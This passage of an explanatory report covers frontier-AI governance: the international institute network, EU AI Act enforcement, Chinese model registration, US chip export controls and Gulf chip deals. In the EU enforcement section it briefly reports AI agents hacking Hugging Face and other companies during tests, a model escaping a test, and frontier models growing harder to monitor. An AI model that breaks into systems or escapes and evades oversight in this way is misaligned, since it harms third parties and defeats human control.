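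### The network of institutes

The British and American institutes also belong to an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what the members do and, like the new names of the British and American institutes, leaves out "safety".

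The network's joint tests have mainly helped members agree on methods. The first exercise, in 2024, used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, which the institutes could run without asking for special access. In later exercises, the institutes compared how well safeguards worked in ten languages and tried out ways of testing agents. Small differences in how two laboratories set up a test can produce different results from the same model, so governments need this work before they can rely on each other's findings. The network does not decide whether a company may release a model, and membership does not entitle an institute to another country's confidential results.

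Neither China nor any Gulf state was a member when the network changed its name. China had set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, earlier in 2025. Because China is outside the network, its testers have no part in developing the shared methods that might one day let the United States and China trust each other's results. The Gulf states will host large data centres running American models, but the network gives them no part in testing those models.

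## Legal duties in the European Union and China

Britain and the United States test frontier models only if the developer agrees, whereas the European Union and China impose legal duties. The EU's strictest model rules depend on how capable a model is, while China's depend mainly on whether a service reaches the Chinese public and could influence opinion.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every firm that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name (a "provider") must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could harm public health, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

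*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Engineers usually estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both quantities would raise the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

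The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but compute is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek's technical report on its December 2024 model, V3, lists 37 billion parameters used per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the same estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with leading American models of the time.

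The Commission can place such a model in the upper tier by its own decision and can amend the threshold. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### What providers must do

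artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties that have applied to providers of models with systemic risk since 2 August 2025. A provider must test its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

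The Act leaves the method largely open, but the safety and security chapter of the code of practice sets one out. Each signatory writes a framework that defines how much risk it will accept. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on its tests and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must also examine the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators.

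The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

As with the Seoul commitments, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but here it must explain that decision to a regulator that can challenge it.

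### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained the power to punish breaches on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can use its enforcement powers in stages.

The first stage is a request for information, which must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 91*. *Article 92* then allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

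The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that this access can include source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot learn what they are looking for.

Article 93 lets the European Commission request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can order a company to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

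The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* applies the same maximum to a provider that withholds information or refuses access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Foreign developers that put models on the EU market have the same duties. They must also appoint a representative in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

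The Commission may struggle to use its powers because it has too few staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission had created a team of 38 to supervise AI companies. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself and is in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Until the environments are ready, the Commission will depend heavily on what the companies tell it.

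### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

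By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by the blog Bot Mutiny in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

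In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion still applied to a model that escaped from a test. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development".

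The broader reading better suits a law about systemic risk, because a model can attack another company's computers before anyone sells access to it. But the exclusion is in the text, and a court may have to decide how the two provisions fit together. For that reason, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as an early test of the law.

Campaigners disagree about what the Commission should focus on. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned it against attending only to hacking and loss of control. She wants it to enforce the duties on fundamental rights and harm to society as well. An open letter described by Uuk is more concerned with frontier risk. It calls for the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, because the strictest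 duties rest on companies' own declarations. Both concerns are reasonable, but the Commission has so few staff that it may have to choose between them.

### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

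The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. These fines are higher than those for failing to control the systemic risks of a frontier model.

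### How China registers AI services

China regulates AI through several laws and agency rules instead of one general AI act. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. These binding rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and internal tools not offered to the public.

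In China, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The company tests its own model, then applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). That office reviews the application before the national CAC decides. A company that builds an app on an already registered model can use a simpler local procedure. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

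A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups cover discrimination, unlawful business practices, violations of individual rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The standard uses three sets of questions:

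- At least 2,000 questions cover all 31 risks. The company draws 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- At least 500 questions call for a refusal, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those the company draws.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those drawn. This prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

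China's regulator examines a chatbot before release in more detail than any American federal agency is legally allowed to, but most of the examination concerns what the chatbot says. The examination's list of 31 risks has no separate entry for helping someone build a biological weapon or for escaping human control.

The standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates, but a company that ignored it would have trouble registering. The EU code works in a similar way, although a company can refuse to sign it and still sell its model.

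### Penalties and newer Chinese rules

The Interim Measures rely on other statutes for most penalties, but also let regulators issue warnings and suspend a service. China's legislature amended one of those statutes, the Cybersecurity Law, in October 2025, raising the highest fines to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) from 1 January 2026. That sum is small for a large developer, which has more reason to fear suspension.

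The amendment also put AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article directs government policy but does not require developers to run any particular test. Separate rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and these rules could apply to an attack by an AI agent.

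The rules on human-like services, in force since July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form emotional ties with users. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to watch for dependence, remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use and bring in a human when a user talked of suicide. Children would have needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. The draft called for a security assessment once a service had one million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The EU bases its threshold on the computing used to train a model rather than on the number of users.

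Foreign companies must follow Chinese rules if they serve the public in mainland China. If a service based abroad does not comply, the CAC can have it blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese officials learn little about the leading American models from registration.

| Step | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations | A public service able to shape opinion or mobilise people |
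| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | Assess security, file the algorithm, prevent banned content |
| Regulator | European Commission, through the AI Office | CAC, with other ministries |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; suspension of the service |
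| Foreign firms | Covered if they put a model on the EU market | Covered if they serve the mainland public; the CAC can have them blocked |
| Main guidance | Code of practice | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0; recommended standards |

### Chinese guidance on extreme risks

China's most explicit official text on extreme risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee and China's cyber emergency centre published in September 2025. It is guidance, with no penalties for ignoring it.

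The framework warns that AI could make knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons easier to obtain, and so weaken existing controls on them. It recommends filtering dangerous material out of training data. It also warns of a loss of control, in which future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for power. Its remedies include keeping people in charge of critical decisions and being able to shut a system down quickly. Ministers named the same dangers in the Seoul statement, which China did not sign. But the framework does not set a level of capability at which a developer must stop.

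The China AI Safety and Development Association could help turn such warnings into tests. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and it made its international debut around the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest of the Carnegie Endowment found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that its main role was to represent China in international discussions.

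Its members can evaluate models, publish research and advise officials. The association is not a regulator and, like Britain's institute, cannot compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release. It has no public record of testing under its own name comparable to the British institute's.

### Does China take catastrophic risk seriously?

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about extreme risks had spread from scientists to the policy elite.

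In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The laboratory's involvement suggests that the Chinese government does not regard these risks as a foreign invention.

Sceptics can point out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a party document that calls for AI *anquan* may mean censorship or protection from hackers as much as control of a dangerous model. The government has also pressed for rapid adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of users by 2027. None of the three Chinese companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul had published one by December 2025.

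The registration tests are the sceptics' best evidence, because they show what Chinese officials do when they can keep a product off the market. The CAC sets detailed numerical limits for political content but has published no equivalent for weapons or loss of control. It may run additional checks in private, but outsiders cannot credit it for these because they have no way to see them.

The evidence suggests that Chinese officials believe the danger is real but have given it lower priority than political control and economic growth. It does not show that China is less serious than the United States, where federal testing for frontier risks is voluntary. A better sign of changed priorities would be a registration rule that required developers to test whether a model could help with weapons or evade human control, and let the CAC refuse a model that failed.

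### Why outsiders still cannot see inside the laboratories

The EU's powers could let European officials examine the internal work of American companies, and of Chinese ones that put models on the EU market. They do not give the US or Chinese government access to Europe's laboratories, or to what the Commission learns about the other country's companies. Article 55 protects the information that providers hand over, including trade secrets. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects it. Independent experts who evaluate a model must also protect confidential information about it.

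Chinese officials can ask a registered company about its training data and algorithms, but they must keep state and commercial secrets confidential. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official permission. If the European Union asked a Chinese developer for model weights, the developer might therefore need the Chinese government's permission before answering.

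The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's Interim Measures exempt research that does not reach the public. Foreign governments would therefore not learn about some of the most sensitive work even if the EU and China shared everything they collected under these laws.

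## Chip controls and access to American models

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European Union's and China's laws on AI models, but it controls who may buy the chips used to train and run frontier models, including chips made abroad. These export controls are binding, and a company that sells without a required licence risks fines and prosecution.

### How a chip licence works

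The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the chip export rules and issues the licences. It first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose as limiting China's ability to modernise its military, not making AI models safer.

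BIS measures chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Since 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. Some chips with a lower TPP also need one if their performance is high relative to their area.

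Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but reads its memory faster than an H100. Memory speed greatly affects how well a chip runs a finished model, so the H20 was more useful than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the US government also required a licence for the H20, then agreed that summer to grant licences.

To sell a controlled chip, a company applies to BIS and names the buyer and the final user. BIS may start from a presumption of approval or of denial, or judge each case on its merits. American law also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. A covered chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

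Because these rules covered shipments of chips, a Chinese company could still rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet, train a model and download the weights. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover such services because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to the rental of computing power, though it suggests that some chips were also sent on to China illegally.

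### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that would have been exempt, including only ten of the EU's 27 members. For many other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have approved licences by default up to a national cap.

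Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it had no full replacement ready. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty about which parts of the old rule still applied.

Trump then relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. From 15 January 2026, BIS would consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which exclude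 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), a seller must show that exporting chips such as the H200 will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. It may ship to China and Macau no more than 50% of the quantity it ships for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the Chinese recipient must screen remote users.

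Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. But Nvidia's chief financial officer told investors in late February that the company had not yet earned any revenue from H200s licensed for China. Sales faced obstacles in China as well as in Washington. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told import agents that the chips could not enter the country.

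Estimates of China's own AI chip output vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which would put the 2025 figure nearer 300,000. Kessler's and Bloomberg's figures are forecasts rather than counts of chips delivered, but even 600,000 is far below the number of H200s that Chinese companies had ordered.

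### The November 2026 rule

On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies must comply with it while public comment remains open until 19 January 2027. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes it as the largest expansion of advanced-chip controls under Trump so far.

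| Situation | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chips for a data centre anywhere that gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP | A licence, if the supplier knows of this use |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports |
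| A data centre that already served such companies above the threshold | A licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027 |
| Computing used only to recommend products or content | No licence for remote access, but a report to BIS |

The rule classifies customers by where their ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The restricted countries also include Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists others, including Cambodia, Belarus and Nicaragua. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a company from an unrestricted country may also need a licence if it uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted country.

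BIS relies on suppliers to find out who uses the chips. A supplier must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after delivery needs permission, even if it lawfully bought its chips for another purpose.

The rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is low by frontier standards, since Colossus had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 adapted for China. At that rate, 750 chips would need about five months. A Chinese company could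 still rent enough computing power within the limit to train a model of 2024 quality, though not for one of 2026's largest training runs. It might also rent from several unconnected operators, since the rule counts capacity together only within one data centre or a linked group.

According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS chose the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would be diverted, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies. But Washington had eased other controls on the Emirati government in July, according to Hawkins's *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (2026).

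The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing, and it advises companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. This claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that renting out computing was outside its remit. BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but it had not become law when the new rule appeared.

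### Control over models

Washington can also restrict access to the models themselves. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial for every destination except the same 18 allies and partners. The November 2026 rule abolished this control, so the United States no longer has an export licence requirement specific to model weights.

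The US government still has influence over American developers. In mid-2026 it placed a hold on Anthropic's model Fable 5, which caused concern among allies. The June order on model testing created no licensing scheme, so a hold had to rest on some other power or on the company's cooperation, and a foreign government would find either hard to predict.

The allies' concern is understandable because a hospital or ministry that uses an American model over the internet can lose access in a day, whereas a country keeps the chips it has bought even if relations with Washington deteriorate. Each American restriction therefore makes open-weight models, including Chinese ones, more attractive.

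### Do the controls buy time for safety?

Supporters argue that the controls keep the United States ahead. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that well-enforced controls could stop China from obtaining the millions of chips he expected the most advanced AI to need.

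A lead over Chinese developers could help safety if American developers used the extra time to test their models more thoroughly. There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. There is less evidence that American companies would use the time for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and export controls do not reduce that competition. The controls would be a much better safety policy if the United States combined them with limits on its own developers.

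Controls can also give Washington something to trade. In autumn 2025 China threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. After Trump met Xi, China suspended most of those restrictions, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This shows Beijing will bargain over export controls, although Washington got minerals in return rather than a safety commitment.

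### The case against controls

Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in opposing the controls, but they do help Huawei by guaranteeing it a home market. If China eventually makes enough good chips, the United States will have lost both the sales and its leverage.

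Lifting the controls would not necessarily stop this. Beijing was pursuing chip self-sufficiency long before 2022, and its treatment of the H200 in January 2026 suggests that it will limit imports even when Washington permits them. The controls have probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

The Chinese government objects on grounds of fairness and development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". When the United States issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls. China's own restrictions on rare earths weaken its complaint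 about coercion, but not its claim that countries have an equal right to develop AI.

The objection also affects talks about safety. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions. An official in Beijing could reasonably suspect that a proposed safety limit, especially one from the government that restricts China's chips, was another way to hold China back. The controls have not prevented all talks, since the two governments agreed to set up their incident line in September 2026.

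America's partners complain instead that Washington treats them as customers to supply or refuse rather than as allies with a say. Singapore signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, the same day that BIS announced a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore. Chip designers in Israel, another founding member, could not qualify for the rule's "authorized" status. A government that learns of such rules at the same time as everyone else has less reason to help enforce them, though Washington can answer that smugglers and resellers operate in friendly countries too.

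### How the gap affects negotiation

An agreement to limit compute would affect the leader and the follower differently. In 2025, the United States had about 75% of known AI supercomputing and China had about 15%. On those figures, if both stopped at their current levels, the United States would keep its five-to-one lead. If each country were instead capped at the current American level, American growth would stop while China could still grow fivefold.

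A government that thinks it leads in AI would rather accept limits that freeze its rival's progress than limits that bind itself. Export controls suit it best because they restrict only the rival. A government that thinks it trails fears that a freeze would make the gap permanent, so before agreeing to anything it will want a limit that applies equally to both sides, access to chips, or time to catch up. Both governments can sincerely support limits on dangerous AI and still reject each other's proposals.

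Washington could offer chips in return for safety limits, but the exchange would be hard to arrange. China could abandon its promise after the chips were delivered, and Washington could not easily take them back. China worries that it might accept inspections and then see a new US administration cancel the licences. Releasing the chips in small batches, each after China had met an agreed condition, would reduce both risks if the two sides could agree on how to check compliance, perhaps through the chips themselves. A promise to warn each other about an escaped AI agent is easier to negotiate because it does not change the balance of compute.

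## The Gulf states: chips and data centres in return for security terms

Gulf states offer capital, energy and land for data centres, and the United States allows advanced chips to go there. In return, the state or its national AI company accepts conditions on who may use the chips. The Middle East Institute's January 2026 memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy".

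### What the conditions cover

The most recent deal gives the clearest public account of the terms. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar by the end of 2028. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), mentions three kinds of requirement and describes them as similar to those in earlier deals in the region:

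- physical access, meaning who can enter a data centre and reach the chips
- remote access, meaning who can log in and run programs on them
- "Know Your Customer" checks, in which the operator finds out who its customers are and who owns them

BIS monitors compliance, but the detailed terms are secret. When the United States approved chip sales to Emirati and Saudi companies in November 2025, people familiar with the deals would not describe the specific security conditions, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Outsiders therefore do not know how often American officials may visit a site or what happens after a small breach.

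In these deals, "safety" and "security" mostly mean protecting data and keeping chips and computing power away from China. None of the published conditions requires anyone to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. The conditions may still reduce one frontier risk, because a model's weights are harder to steal from a guarded building with strict login controls. They don't address the risk of an approved customer using a dangerous model.

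The UAE has also pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. Its ambassador in Washington responded to the November 2025 approval by listing Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

### How the UAE got its chips

G42, based in Abu Dhabi, is the UAE's main AI company. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 once relied partly on Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. NDTV Profit reports that G42 promised American lawmakers it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its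 holdings in Chinese companies.

That break cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies said they had assured the American and Emirati governments, in a binding agreement, that they would develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. The investment and board seat gave Microsoft a commercial reason to watch G42's conduct and a position from which to do so, though as G42's partner it is hardly a neutral inspector.

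During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is more than 16 times the power xAI's Colossus supercomputer needed in March 2025. The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

These figures are for planned capacity. In late October 2026, EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) still described Stargate UAE as under construction. The article, from a Middle Eastern business publication, cites an estimate that the whole Middle East had roughly 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity of all kinds, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 in planning. The finished campus would have about five times the region's existing capacity.

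Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In autumn 2025 BIS let American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, use advanced chips in the UAE, but Emirati companies had to wait. Smith said Microsoft had met "very strict conditions". On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At Colossus's ratio of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use around 1% of the planned campus's power capacity. GB300s need more power than most of the chips in Colossus, but even at double that ratio G42's allowance would use only about 2%.

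### The July 2026 rule

The UAE gained much wider access on 10 July 2026, when a BIS rule moved it into Country Group A:5, a category for close American partners. It was the first Arab state to get this status, according to Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*. The new status does not by itself free the whole country from chip licences. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement and exempts only approved recipients:

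| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced chips under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed; state-owned companies do not count |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
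| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the approved list |

G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their status in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The rule does not explain what becoming American would involve. A company might move its headquarters, accept an American parent or sell most of its shares to Americans. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies. But Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mostly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

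G42's approval also leaves limits on which customers it can serve. The July text preserves the general restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users, and the November 2026 rule on remote access added its limit for Chinese customers to that part of the regulations. A supplier that knows G42 will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies should therefore still need a licence, despite G42's approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export status, so the UAE could lose its new category if it did so.

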